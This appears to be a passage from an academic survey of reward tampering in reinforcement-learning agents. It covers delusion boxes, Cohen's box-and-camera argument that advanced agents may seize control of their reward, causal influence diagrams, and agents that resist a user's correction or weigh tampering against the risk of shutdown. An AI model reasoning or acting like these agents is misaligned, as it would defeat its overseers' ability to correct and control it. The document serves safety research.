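On the dispositional account, the reward-maximising agent desires the reward signal, because it takes whatever action it believes will raise it. But it does so because Ring and Orseau defined its utility that way. They show what follows if a capable agent wants the signal, but not whether training produces agents that want it. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, warn against reading too much into such results, since neural networks do not update their beliefs perfectly, though they expect agents to come closer to this ideal as they grow more intelligent. Better reasoning still wouldn't settle what an agent wants, because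 Ring and Orseau's four agents reason equally well but want different things.

Schroeder's reward-based account could imply that AIXI has no intrinsic desires, even though AIXI is designed purely to maximise reward. This follows if desire requires a kind of learning in which reward strengthens the behaviour that led to it. AIXI doesn't learn this way, because it updates its beliefs after every observation and then plans afresh.

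### Utility beyond the latest observation

Several researchers responded by changing what the agent's utility depends on. *Value learners & wireheading* explains a proposal that Daniel Dewey made in 2011. Dewey's agent is unsure which utility function is correct. For every possible history of actions and observations, it has a rule that gives the probability of each candidate U. It scores a possible future history h by

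Σ_U P(U | h) · U(h)

The agent judges each future by the beliefs about utility it would have in that future. Suppose a drone has to deliver a sandwich to a customer who is equally likely to be at home or at work. If the drone judged by its present beliefs, it would see no benefit in finding out where the customer was, because both destinations would look equally good. Judging by its later beliefs, it sees that finding out will let it deliver to the right place.

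The history includes the agent's own actions, so the rule can distinguish seeing a clean floor from seeing one after hanging a photograph in front of the camera, but the designer still has to write a rule that does this. Another problem arises when the evidence about utility comes from people. An agent with a button that could rewrite human brains might press it to make people endorse something easier to achieve. The post suggests having the agent plan as if its actions could not influence that evidence, though it calls this a "weird doublethink".

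Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed that an agent should use its history to infer a model of the world, and then calculate utility from the state of the model. He compares this with his concern for his dogs. He can't see or hear them, but he believes that they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges from this belief that they are reasonably happy. If q is the most probable model and z a possible history of the world's hidden states, the utility is

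u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

Hibbard's main example is an environment with three hidden variables, each true or false. They follow a regular pattern, except that at every step one of them has a 1% chance of taking the wrong value. The agent can see two of the variables and gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly guesses the third. It can also replace what it sees with anything else. If it does, it stops noticing the random changes, and its guesses gradually get worse until they are no better than tossing a coin. Hibbard proves that the agent will therefore leave its observations alone.

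This agent protects its observations only because it needs them to guess well. Hibbard notes that in a world without random changes, an agent that had learned the pattern would no longer value observing. It would have no motive to use the box either, but might still do so. An agent can therefore protect a sensor out of an instrumental desire for information, and failing to protect it need not indicate a desire for the signal.

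Hibbard argues from examples and says that the approach won't work in every environment. The designer has to describe what matters before the agent has learned its model, and the description must then match something in that model. A utility function that requires John Smith to be healthy is useless if the agent can't identify John Smith. The model may also be wrong. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard replies that bad models cause much simpler disasters, since someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer could shoot himself. That is true, but an agent that mistook a photograph for a clean floor would assign itself high utility and might have no reason to look for its mistake.

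### Reward as evidence

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, compare the choice between these designs to Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives people pleasant delusions but makes them useless to the real world. A reward maximiser would enter the machine, unlike an agent with a utility function over states of the world. But that utility function is hard to write if the task is vague or the agent's model is an opaque neural network, so they wanted an agent that could learn it from reward.

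Their example is a chess player. A judge looks at the board and awards 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. This is the inner reward, ř = u*(s), where s is the state of the world and u* is the true utility function, which the agent does not know. The agent receives only the observed reward:

r = d_s(ř)

The delusion function d_s describes what the agent's sensors do to ř, the number the judge awards. If the sensors work properly, d_s(ř) = ř. If the agent has rigged them to report a win, d_s(ř) = 1 whatever the judge awards.

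The agent uses r as evidence about u*. It values an action by adding up the following over every state s, reward r and candidate utility function u:

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · B(r | s) · C(u | s, r) · u(s)

B stands for the agent's predictions about states and observed rewards, and C for its beliefs about the utility function. Everitt and Hutter prove that this design is not enough to prevent reward tampering, even though a falsified reward is poor evidence and an agent that cares about u* should have no use for it. Their agent treats every observed reward as the true utility of the state, so if it receives 1 in some state, it concludes that the state is worth 1. V(a) then equals the expected reward, and the agent behaves like an ordinary reward maximiser.

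They illustrate this with a player that can either lose or keep the game neutral. The player assigns probability 2/3 to a utility function that values losing at −1, and 1/3 to one that values it at 1. Both value a neutral position at 0. Without tampering, the expected value of losing is (2/3)(−1) + (1/3)(1) = −1/3, so the player should keep the game neutral. But if it loses and sets its observed reward to 1, it will become certain of the less likely utility function, because only that function gives 1 for a loss. It would then value the loss at 1, which is more than the 0 from a neutral position, so it loses on purpose and falsifies the evidence that losing is bad.

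Everitt and Hutter's solution is to restrict the agent's actions. An action is allowed only if, in every state it could lead to, the probability the agent assigns to observing each reward, B(r | s), equals the probability implied by its beliefs about utility, C(r | s). The rule forbids the falsified loss because the player would be certain to observe a reward of 1 afterward, while its beliefs about utility give that reward a probability of only 1/3. The rule is a version of a principle from Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection* (2015), which concerns agents that manipulate the process by which they learn values.

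For any allowed action, the agent's possible later beliefs about utility average out to its present beliefs. The observed reward then drops out of the formula:

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s)

The agent has nothing to gain by falsifying its reward with the actions it is allowed to take, and it can still learn from the reward it gets. Under the rule that limits its actions, deciding to look in the fridge shouldn't change the agent's belief about whether there is milk, but seeing the milk should. Holding up a picture of milk while looking would break the rule, because the agent would know beforehand what it was going to see.

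Everitt and Hutter also tested a small computer model with 20 states, combining five situations with four sensor settings. The ordinary reward maximiser always chose the sensor setting that reported the highest reward. The restricted agent chose only among allowed actions, which left the sensors accurate under most configurations of the model.

The result assumes that the agent's two sets of beliefs agree whenever its sensors work. The designer could try to arrange this by calibrating the beliefs in a few situations where the sensors are known to work. The result also assumes that at least one action is allowed, and that the sensors stay accurate unless the agent deliberately interferes with them. The candidate utility functions must not favour tampering, because a function that equates utility with the sensor's reading fits every possible reward, so no evidence could count against it. The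 proof covers only one action followed by one reward. Even under these assumptions, the rule permits some falsification. In a neutral position the player already expects a reward of 0, so it may fix its sensors at 0, though it has no motive to.

The restriction leaves the original value formula unchanged, and that formula still gives the falsified loss a value of 1, more than it gives the neutral game. Everitt and Hutter say that reprogramming the reward would be "ideal for the agent" if the rule didn't exclude it. So if we saw this agent leave its sensors alone, we would be wrong to conclude that it preferred an accurate reward.

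An agent that allowed for its own tampering, however, would know that its sensors always reported 1, so it would learn nothing from seeing a 1. It would keep its original beliefs and value the falsified loss at −1/3. For this agent, treating reward as evidence would be enough to remove the motive to tamper. Everitt and Hutter think such a design would probably solve the problem, but fear that in most cases it would be too hard to specify how every possible change to the sensors affects the reward. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* takes another approach, in which the agent never observes reward and has to estimate it through experiments that may be costly.

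### Human reward as evidence

People may treat their own reward signals in a similar way, according to de Font-Reaulx, who cites related work by Everitt on corrupted reward channels. De Font-Reaulx starts from two roles that reward seems to play. It has to be simple enough for the brain to produce innately, as it does in response to sugar or injury, and it has to be what a person is ultimately trying to get. No single thing seems to play both roles, because people also pursue science and love, and many would refuse a life spent pressing a button that triggers reward. On this view, the mind tries to estimate and maximise a hidden quantity called basic value, and reward signals are evidence about it, much as signals from the retina are evidence about how far away an object is.

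An artificially produced reward signal would then be misleading evidence, like an optical illusion that people can discount once they know its cause. This view fits the chess player that allows for its own tampering, and it could explain why someone who reads about B-19 might not want an electrode like his.

But an agent can discount the signal only if it knows where the signal came from and uses that knowledge, and an agent that learns by a simple process may do neither. De Font-Reaulx notes that temporal-difference learning can reach the right values if its signals are correct on average, but not if they are systematically wrong. If healthy eating has basic value and sugar produces the signal, the learner will overvalue sugar. An electrode would mislead it too, so a rat that learned this way would come to overvalue the pedal even if it was trying to maximise basic value all along. B-19's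 protests might likewise show only that he had come to overestimate the button's value.

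## An agent unsure whether reward is a number or what the number reports

An agent that treats reward signals as evidence, as de Font-Reaulx thinks people do, has to work out what they are evidence of, and it may reach an answer its designers did not intend. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an ideal agent can never tell the signal from what it represents. If people send the agent a large reward because something about the world pleases them, it may conclude that they were pleased by sending the reward. No observation can refute that conclusion, and an agent that reaches it has a reason to tamper with the signal.

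### The box and the camera

The thought experiment starts with a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. The box is always right, so a badly chosen reward can't explain what follows. A camera points at the display, a program reads the number in the picture, and the agent receives that reading as its reward.

Telling the agent to make the world better may not prevent tampering. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen says that information about a goal has to reach the agent through some physical process. An agent that acts in the physical world may be able to interfere with that process.

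The agent also has to learn where its reward comes from. So far, every reward has equalled both the number on the box and the number the camera saw. Under the hypothesis Cohen calls the distal, or far, model, reward is the number on the box, while under the proximal, or near, model, it is the number the camera sees. Both models fit the data equally well as long as nothing comes between the box and the camera. The cleaning robot could likewise be unsure whether it earns points for clean floors or for photographs of clean floors.

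To find out, the agent can hold a card between the box and the camera. Suppose the box shows 0.6 and the card has a 1 on it. The far model predicts a reward of 0.6 and the near model predicts 1. The agent receives whatever number the camera records, so it receives 1 and rejects the far model. In an article republished by The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter say that the agent would then try to maximise the number its camera records. It might also test even nearer models, such as one in which reward is the number travelling down a wire behind the camera.

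Ring and Orseau's reward-maximising agent knew from the start that reward was the number it received, and only had to learn about the delusion box. Cohen's agent could at first think the far model much more likely and still end up holding a card in front of the camera.

### What the argument assumes

The argument concerns "sufficiently advanced" agents and makes six assumptions about them.

| Assumption | Its role in the argument | Where it could fail |
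|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses: the agent can guess how its environment works, including where reward comes from, at least as well as a person | It thinks of the near model | A program with a narrow task that it can do well without asking where reward comes from |
| Planning: it acts rationally when unsure, and understands the value of information | It will pay to find out which model is right | An agent that always plans for the worst |
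| Open-mindedness: it has no large initial bias toward the far model | It takes the near model seriously | A program that has only ever played chess |
| Cheap tests: trying out the models costs little | The test is worth its price | An agent that cares only about its next few rewards |
| Opportunity: an agent with enough possible actions can probably find a way to seize control of its reward | It can secure the reward permanently | An agent sealed in a room with its operator |
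| Superiority: a more capable agent will probably beat a less capable one if winning is possible | People can't stop it | An agent no more capable than people |

Cohen supports the assumption about hypotheses with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, the agent has to spend its first few attempts at each game working out what raises the score. Some useful jobs are like this, because nobody can tell the agent beforehand everything that will count as success.

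The assumption about open-mindedness depends more on the agent's situation. For a chess program, "I get reward when I win" is a very simple model. The near model would have to include the Earth, a computer on it that simulates chess, and a process in that computer that records wins. Cohen accepts that a rational chess program might never test something so complicated. But an agent whose job already requires it to understand computers and cameras needs to add very little to reach the near model. The argument doesn't establish how much initial bias a real system would have, which is an empirical question.

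The assumptions about opportunity and superiority matter only for the further conclusion that tampering would be catastrophic. Cohen and Hutter argue that the agent would never stop trying to raise the probability that the camera sees a 1 forever. It could always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and people, which would leave none for people to live on. In *Threat Model Literature Review* (2022), Kenton, Shah and colleagues found this part of the argument brief and somewhat weak. Cohen replied by repeating the point about energy, and agreed that a half-hearted, temporary intervention would not be catastrophic.

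Another suggestion is to have other advanced agents guard the reward channel. Cohen answers that the guards would tamper with their own rewards if they could, so a more capable agent could offer to secure maximum reward for all of them, and they would have no reason to refuse. This argument depends on the guards also satisfying the assumptions that lead to tampering.

### When testing pays

An example with invented figures shows why a rational agent might run the test. The agent gives each model a probability of one half and will act for ten steps. If it leaves the camera alone, it gets a reward of 0.6 a step. If the far model is true, holding up a card marked 1 only distracts it from useful work, and its reward falls by 0.1 for that step. If the near model is true, holding up the card gives it a reward of 1 a step.

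| Plan | Total if the far model is true | Total if the near model is true | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the camera alone | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Hold up the card for one step, then do whatever the result favours | 5.9 | 10.0 | 7.95 |
| Hold up the card for all ten steps | 5.0 | 10.0 | 7.5 |

Testing is the best plan because a wrong guess costs 0.1 once, while a right guess gains 0.4 at every step. More generally, if the agent gives the near model probability p and will act for n steps, testing beats leaving the camera alone when

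0.4 · n · p > 0.1 · (1 − p)

With a single step, the agent should test only if it gives the near model more than a 20% chance. With ten steps, the threshold falls to about 2.4%, and with a thousand, to 0.025%. This is why short-sighted agents are less likely to experiment. Cohen gives the extreme case of an agent that shouldn't test because it thinks one model is a billion times likelier than the other and cares only about its next five rewards.

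The figures change if people are watching and may switch the agent off after the first step for holding up the card. It would then lose all its later reward. If the agent considers the two models equally likely, testing is worthwhile only if the chance of being switched off is below about 27%. An agent that expects close supervision will therefore leave the camera alone, even though it is just as curious about its reward as before.

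Cohen has also designed a pessimistic agent, which judges each plan by the worst result that any reasonably plausible model predicts. In the example, the worst result of testing is 5.9 and the worst result of leaving the camera alone is 6.0, so this agent doesn't test. It may consider the near model just as likely as the other agent does, so we could infer from its restraint that it was cautious, but not whether it cared about the state of the world.

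### What a first act of tampering shows

At even odds, the agent has two reasons to hold up the card. Holding it up brings an average of 0.75 a step instead of 0.6, so it is worthwhile even for an agent that can learn nothing from the result. Over ten steps, this accounts for 1.5 of the 1.95 that the agent gains by testing. The other 0.45 comes from being able to put the card down if the far model turns out to be true.

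Now suppose the agent gives the near model only a 10% chance, so it thinks its reward probably depends on the state of the world. It expects a reward of 0.55 on the first step if it holds up the card, which is less than it would get by leaving the camera alone. But over the ten steps it expects 6.31 if it tests and 6.0 if it doesn't, so it tampers to find out which model is right. If we saw it hold up the card, we would be wrong to conclude that it had a settled desire for the signal.

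This uncertainty makes the tampering test harder to interpret, because even an agent's first informed choice to tamper may be an experiment. The agent's next actions are more informative, although the result of tampering may already have changed what it pursues.

An experimenter could distinguish curiosity from a settled pursuit of the signal by offering a card that lowers the signal, since only an agent that is still unsure has a reason to use it. Suppose the agent may hold up a card marked 0.2 on the first step only. On the second step it must either fix a card marked 1 in front of the camera for good or throw that card away. The other figures stay the same. An agent that is sure of the near model will decline the low card, because it would lose 0.4 and learn nothing. An agent at even odds will use it, because it learns from the result whether to fix the other card in place, which raises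 its expected total from 7.35 to 7.55.

Someone might object that the agent wanted the signal all along and was only unsure what caused it. Cohen says that "it believes reward comes from winning at chess" and "it just wants to win at chess" describe the same thing, provided the agent is fully convinced. The two descriptions do predict the same behaviour while the agent is convinced, but they predict different behaviour once it has doubts. On the dispositional account, the two agents have different desires, because one that pursues reward and merely believes that it comes from winning will lose interest in chess when it finds an easier source, while one that wants to win will keep playing.

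The objection is right about an agent whose program counts any number that arrives as reward. The card resolves that agent's uncertainty about what its reward is. But Cohen and colleagues also describe their ideal agent as making observations that inform it about its goal, which suggests a different design. An agent that treats the number only as a message about what people want learns nothing from the card, like the chess player that allows for its own tampering.

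Such an agent might never resolve its uncertainty. If it considers the two possibilities equally likely, its best plan in the example is to hold up the card at every step while improving the world as well as it can, which is worth 7.5. A cleaning robot of this kind would hang a photograph in front of the camera and keep sweeping, so it would tamper without having decided that it wanted the signal.

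### Objections to the route to tampering

One of Cohen's interviewers suggests teaching the agent that the card doesn't count, by having people hold cards in front of the camera during training and press a button to mark those rewards as false. Cohen answers that the near model can fit this training by becoming "reward is the number the camera sees unless someone presses the button". The exception makes the near model more complicated, so the agent should find it less likely. Cohen would like people to study whether enough such exceptions could make an agent ignore the near model. In the example, the exceptions would have to lower its probability below 2.4% for an agent with ten steps ahead of it, and below one in 4,000 for an agent with a thousand.

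The interviewers also ask why the agent would bother with the camera if it could change its own code, which sounds easier. Cohen replies that setting a memory cell to 1 helps the agent little if people notice and shut the computer down, so it would still have to protect the cell. The agent also wouldn't edit itself to believe the far model, because it might be discarding the correct hypothesis and losing all the reward that came with it.

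Shortening the agent's horizon does more to remove the motive. Cohen proposes sealing an agent in a room with a human operator and having it care only about reward it receives before the operator leaves. The agent might still manipulate the operator into giving undeserved rewards, but it would gain nothing from plans that produced reward after the operator left. The shorter horizon doesn't make the agent care whether the operator is really satisfied.

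*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which restates the argument, considers an AI that never tampered in training because people were watching it. According to the paper, the AI would need a high level of understanding of computing and machine learning to work out that something it had never tried would bring much more reward. A less capable agent might therefore leave the camera alone only because it hadn't thought of the card, and start tampering after it had learned more about computers, with no change in what it wanted.

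Human evolution seems to offer a counterexample. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet most people don't try to have as many as possible. Cohen replies that evolution is slow and acts only on lives that people actually live, so it has had no time to adapt us to sperm banks. A learning algorithm with a model of the world could also train on imagined situations, including ones in which an old habit no longer brings reward. This is a reason to expect better algorithms to produce more determined reward-seekers, but it is a prediction about future systems. Turner denies that trained policies need to reason about reward at all. Cohen replies with similar confidence that an agent could hardly become far better than any person at getting reward without trying to get it.

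## An agent that judges the future by its present reward function

The woman who read about the electrode and declined it judged the future by what she already wanted. Engineers can design an agent to choose the same way. Even if it knows how to change its reward function, it scores every possible future with the function it has when it chooses. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this design for a program that could rewrite all of its own code, including its reward function. In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues found that the design removes the usual motive to tamper, though one version gives the agent a motive to resist correction.

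### Rocks and diamonds

Their main example is a gridworld, a small board on which the agent moves one tile at a time. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them, and part of the board is a goal area. The reward at each step is

R = Θ_diamond · (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock · (rocks in the goal area)

The designer wants diamonds, so Θ_diamond should be +1 and Θ_rock should be −1. Each setting has its own tile on the board, and the agent flips the setting between +1 and −1 by standing on that tile. Stepping on another tile, which represents the user, sets both to their intended values. The agent needs this correction because the reward function starts out rewarding rocks instead of diamonds.

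The designer assumes that the agent will stay off the two settings tiles and won't walk around the user. Breaking either assumption counts as tampering. A standard reward maximiser does best by getting both settings to +1 and then collecting both rocks and diamonds.

### Causal influence diagrams

Everitt and colleagues look for motives like this one by drawing a causal influence diagram. Squares in the diagram stand for the agent's decisions, diamond shapes for the rewards it tries to maximise, and circles for everything else. A solid arrow from one item to another means that the first may directly affect the second. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. In the gridworld, two of the paths from the agent's first action to its next reward are

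A_1 → S_2 → R_2

A_1 → Θ_2 → R_2

Here A_1 is the action, S_2 is the state of the board afterwards, Θ_2 is the reward function at that point, and R_2 is the reward. The agent uses the first path when it pushes a diamond into the goal area, and the second when it steps on a settings tile. The second path runs through the reward function, so the agent may have a motive to tamper with it.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give the exact rule. Suppose an agent could use its decision to change one variable, X, while everything else stayed as it was. If this would change the reward it expects, it has what they call an instrumental control incentive on X. In symbols, there is some decision d for which, under every optimal policy,

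E[U_{X_d}] ≠ E[U]

U is the agent's total utility, and U_{X_d} is the utility the agent would get if X alone took the value it would have under d. They prove that a diagram with a single decision allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to a utility.

The definition separates motives from side effects. A program rewarded when users click on posts may have a motive to change their opinions if some opinions make users click more. Its designers could instead reward it for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the users' original preferences. The posts might still change users' opinions, but the program would earn no extra reward from the change.

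If a diagram has no path through the reward function, the agent has no motive to tamper with that function. Even if there is a path, the agent may still have no motive. For instance, an agent whose reward function already gives the maximum reward in every state gains nothing by changing it, even though it could. A diagram also doesn't show how strong a motive is, and its accuracy depends on how well the designer knows what causes what.

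### Two ways to add up reward

A standard agent choosing an action at time k tries to maximise the expected value of

Σ R(S_t; Θ_t)

where the sum covers all the steps from k + 1 to the end. It scores each future state with whatever reward function it will have by then. An agent that uses its present function maximises

Σ R(S_t; Θ_k)

The only difference is the subscript on Θ. The present function, Θ_k, already exists when the agent acts, so no action can change it, even though the agent's total would be higher if Θ_k assigned higher rewards. This removes the path from the action through the reward function to the reward.

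Suppose an agent has three steps left and its reward function gives a reward of 1 for each diamond it delivers. It can deliver one diamond per step, or it can spend the first step replacing the function with one that always returns 10. The standard agent expects a total reward of 3 from delivering diamonds and 20 from tampering, so it tampers.

An agent that uses its present reward function may foresee how it would behave after changing that function. With the new function, it would get 10 whatever it did, so it would have no reason to deliver anything. If it then sat idle, the result would be worth 0 by its present function. Leaving the function alone is worth 3, so the agent does not change it.

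Another agent might use its present function but ignore how tampering would change its aims. It assumes it will keep delivering diamonds after tampering, so it expects 2 from tampering and 3 from leaving the function alone. It doesn't tamper either, but only because tampering takes up a step. The table also shows what each agent expects if it can tamper while delivering the first diamond.

| Agent | Leaves the function alone | Tampers, losing a step | Tampers without losing a step |
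|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3 | 20 | 21 |
| Uses its present function and foresees an idle successor | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Uses its present function and ignores the change in its aims | 3 | 2 | 3 |

In the last case, the agent that ignores the change has no preference. It might tamper by accident and then stop delivering diamonds, which it did not expect to do.

Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, report a small experiment with an earlier version of the gridworld. The reward function at first rewarded diamonds, but the board had more rocks than diamonds, and the agent could make rocks count instead by pushing a word elsewhere. A standard learner soon discovered this and collected rocks. The other agent learned two sets of value estimates, one for getting rocks into the goal area and one for diamonds, and followed whichever set matched the present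 reward function. It did not tamper, so it got less reward than the standard learner but did much better at collecting diamonds. If it pushed the word by accident, it could switch to rocks.

### Resisting and accepting correction

An agent whose reward function changes may undo its own work. It might push rocks into the goal area and then, after a correction to its reward function, drag them out to make room for diamonds. Economists and decision theorists call such behaviour time-inconsistent (TI). Everitt and colleagues call an agent TI-considering if it plans for changes in its own aims, and TI-ignoring if it plans as if its aims will stay the same.

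The TI-considering agent protects its reward function from its user as well as from itself. Suppose the function mistakenly gives 1 for each rock and 0 for each diamond, and the user will correct it after the first step unless the agent spends that step getting away. If the agent stays, it will deliver one rock before the correction and its successor will deliver diamonds, for a total of 1 under the present function. If it gets away, it can deliver two rocks, for a total of 2, so it avoids the user. The TI-ignoring agent expects to deliver three rocks if it stays and two if it gets away, so it stays. After the correction, it delivers diamonds instead.

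The same thing happens in the gridworld. The TI-considering agent walks around the user, stays off the settings tiles and collects rocks. Walking around the user counts as tampering because it breaks one of the designer's assumptions, but the agent does it because it wants rocks, not the reward signal. Keeping a mistaken reward function in place is therefore not enough to show that an agent wants a high reward signal.

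The TI-ignoring agent takes the route past the user, who happens to stand next to its starting tile, and collects diamonds, as the designer intended. But it has no motive to seek out the correction. If the user stood in a distant corner, this agent would collect rocks too.

These results depend on three assumptions about the reward function. The first is that the function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people could read the function, an agent might change it to convince them that the agent would cooperate. The second is that changing the function doesn't help the agent predict what will happen in the world. If it did, a TI-considering agent might tamper to learn something from the user's reaction. The third is that the reward for a future state depends only on the state, not on which reward function the agent has by then. Everitt and colleagues accept that these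 assumptions will often hold only in part.

A designer's choice of version should depend on whether accidental changes or uncorrected mistakes are the greater danger. Some familiar learning algorithms already behave more like one version than the other. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies agents whose chosen actions are sometimes overridden, for instance by a supervisor or by damage to a robot's motors. Q-learning ignores the interference because it updates its estimates with the value of the best next action, regardless of which action follows. It learns the policy that would be best without interference, so it learns neither to evade a supervisor nor to avoid damaging itself.

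A related algorithm, Sarsa, usually updates its estimates using the action that follows, so it can learn to avoid situations in which interference would reduce its reward. Evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and favour those that receive the most reward, can go further and may favour a policy that looks acceptable to an overseer who inspects it before letting it act. Q-learning is still vulnerable to reward tampering because it learns from whatever reward signal it receives. It therefore resembles the TI-ignoring agent only in how it treats changes to its later actions.

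Everitt and colleagues also describe agents that plan for corrections without resisting them. One kind, like the chess player that treats reward as evidence, treats whatever the user tells it as evidence about a fixed, intended reward function. Another kind pursues the reward function that would have resulted if it had followed some harmless policy, such as going to the user and staying there. Its actual actions can't change that function, so it gains nothing by manipulating the user. But both kinds still have a reason to learn more about their goal, and Everitt and colleagues warn that such an agent might forcefully interrogate the user. The second kind may also ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the harmless policy.

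### Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents

The distinction between the two versions comes from an earlier paper about agents that can rewrite themselves, *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016). It describes a chess program that sends its moves as text. A bug lets the program send a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it exploits the bug depends on which utility function it uses to score the future and on how it expects to act later.

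| Agent | Scores the future with | Expects its later actions to come from | Theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the utility function it will have then | its present policy (the result also holds for its future policy) | Switching to a function that always returns 1 is optimal |
| Ignorant | its present utility function | its present policy | Modifying itself makes no difference to the value it expects |
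| Realistic | its present utility function | the policy it will have then | If its first policy is optimal, every later policy acts just as well by its original utility function |

In this model, utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, so with a discount factor γ no agent can get more than 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). The hedonistic agent reaches this maximum by always using the bug. Afterwards it may play any moves, and in the worst case it cares only about surviving to enjoy its utility.

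The ignorant agent expects to play the same moves whether or not it uses the bug, so it predicts the same games and gives them the same score. The TI-ignoring agent in the example likewise expected 3 either way when tampering took no time. The main risk is that the ignorant agent will damage itself by accident.

The realistic agent sees that a successor with a utility of 1 for everything would play worse chess. If a possible successor would do worse in any situation it might face, creating it has a lower expected value than staying the same, so an optimal agent won't create it. The same reasoning applies to the successor's own successors. The theorem allows harmless modifications, such as one that makes the program faster.

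The realistic agent is the TI-considering agent under an earlier name, and it resists correction in the same way. If it is supposed to learn its values by updating its utility function, it will prefer to become an agent that doesn't learn. It may also stop exploring, because exploration usually lowers utility in the short run.

The theorem also assumes that the agent always picks the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, show that small errors can undo it. Suppose the agent sometimes settles for an action whose value is up to ε below the best. Since it discounts the future, a modification that does its harm much later costs little by its present reckoning, and may fall within this margin. After t steps, the expected future utility it has lost can be as large as

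ε / γ^(t−1)

up to a maximum of 1/(1 − γ). If ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.9, the possible loss grows tenfold about every 22 steps, and after about 66 steps it reaches 10, which is all the utility there is. This is the worst case, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent would do so badly. Agents that choose perfectly but have slightly wrong beliefs or a slightly wrong utility function don't deteriorate in this way. The result adds another possible explanation for tampering, since an agent could drift into it through a series of small mistakes without ever having wanted the signal.

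The realistic chess program leaves its utility function alone, but it might still alter the chessboard program so that it appears to be winning. Everitt, Filan and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't rule this out.

### Tampering with the inputs

Input tampering feeds the reward function false information without changing the function itself, as Ring and Orseau's delusion box does. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to have arrived, and stops driving.

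In another version of the gridworld, the agent sees only four tiles at a time, and the reward function counts the diamonds the agent sees in the goal area. The agent can add a false diamond to its view by stepping on a special tile, as if it had taped a small picture to its camera lens. The picture moves with the agent. To get the most reward, the agent tapes up four false diamonds and walks to the goal area. If it tries to add a fifth picture, they all fall off and it can see properly again.

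Judging by the present reward function does not prevent this. The present function counts diamonds in the picture, so it scores false diamonds as highly as real ones, and the agent doesn't need to change the function. The agent's only reason not to fake the picture is that it needs accurate information itself, and it loses that reason if the reward function has a separate camera.

A designer could in principle make the reward function depend on everything the agent has seen and done. The function could then give reward only if the agent stepped up, stepped right and stopped, which is the correct solution in this gridworld. Everitt and colleagues show that such a function exists for any task that some fixed rule of behaviour can reliably complete. But a designer who knew the rule could program the agent to follow it directly.

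They think a more practical remedy is Hibbard's idea of basing utility on the agent's model of the world. A planning agent summarises what it has seen and done in a belief state, B_t, which it uses to predict what it will see next. The designer gives this belief state to the reward function in place of the latest observation:

R(B_t; Θ)

An agent that has just taped a picture of a diamond to its lens knows where the picture came from. If its beliefs about the real diamonds don't change, neither does its reward. Training could produce beliefs that track the real diamonds, because the picture can come off, and the agent needs to know where the diamonds are to predict what it will see when that happens.

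This works only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly. Suppose an agent is 90% sure that a diamond is in the goal area and represents this as (0.9, 0.1). After more training, it might represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function still based on the old order would then score the agent as if it were 90% sure that the diamond was missing. A TI-considering agent that foresaw this would, unlike a TI-ignoring one, have a reason to stop its model of the world from changing or to ensure that its reward function changed to match.

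An agent might also find and aim for belief states that the function wrongly scores as success. If nothing the agent could observe would show whether the task was done, its beliefs would contain no information about this for the function to reward.

### Applying the rule while an agent learns

An agent that learns by trial and error changes what it values with every update. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) applies the same principle to these updates. Its agent learns a model of reward and an estimate of future value. When the agent receives a reward that its model did not predict, it simulates training with and without the new experience. It scores the two resulting policies with its present model and estimate, and keeps the experience only if including it doesn't lower the score.

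One test used a version of rocks and diamonds in which a switch raises the reward for a rock from −1 to +10. The program first trained on a board without the switch, where it learned to value diamonds and not rocks. When it encountered the switch, it predicted that learning from the experience would lead it to push rocks, so it discarded the experience. An ordinary learner learned to exploit the +10 reward. Across four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, the program did about as well as a learner trained on the true reward.

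The timing of the check mattered. In another of the gridworlds, Opryshko and colleagues compared the policy before and after each update, and this did not reliably prevent hacking. By the time the policy changed, the value estimate and the reward model already favoured the new behaviour, much as someone who has tried the electrode may judge it differently from someone who has only heard about it. The program has to judge the experience before learning from it, while its old values are still in place.

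The program also needs the right values from the start. Without early training on a board where hacking was impossible, it behaved like the ordinary learner. Opryshko and colleagues say that it would not have stopped the boat in *Coast Runners* from circling to collect boosts, because the boat's reward function did give reward for boosts and the program would have learned to value them. In a gardening task, a bucket made every tile look like a watered tomato, and the program resisted the bucket only because the researchers gave it a model of the world that the bucket could not distort.

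If this program ignored a switch that would raise its reward, we could not conclude that it had weighed the reward against the diamonds and chosen the diamonds. It may have pressed the switch earlier, while exploring, and a filter may have stopped it from learning from the result.

### Whether the agent wants diamonds

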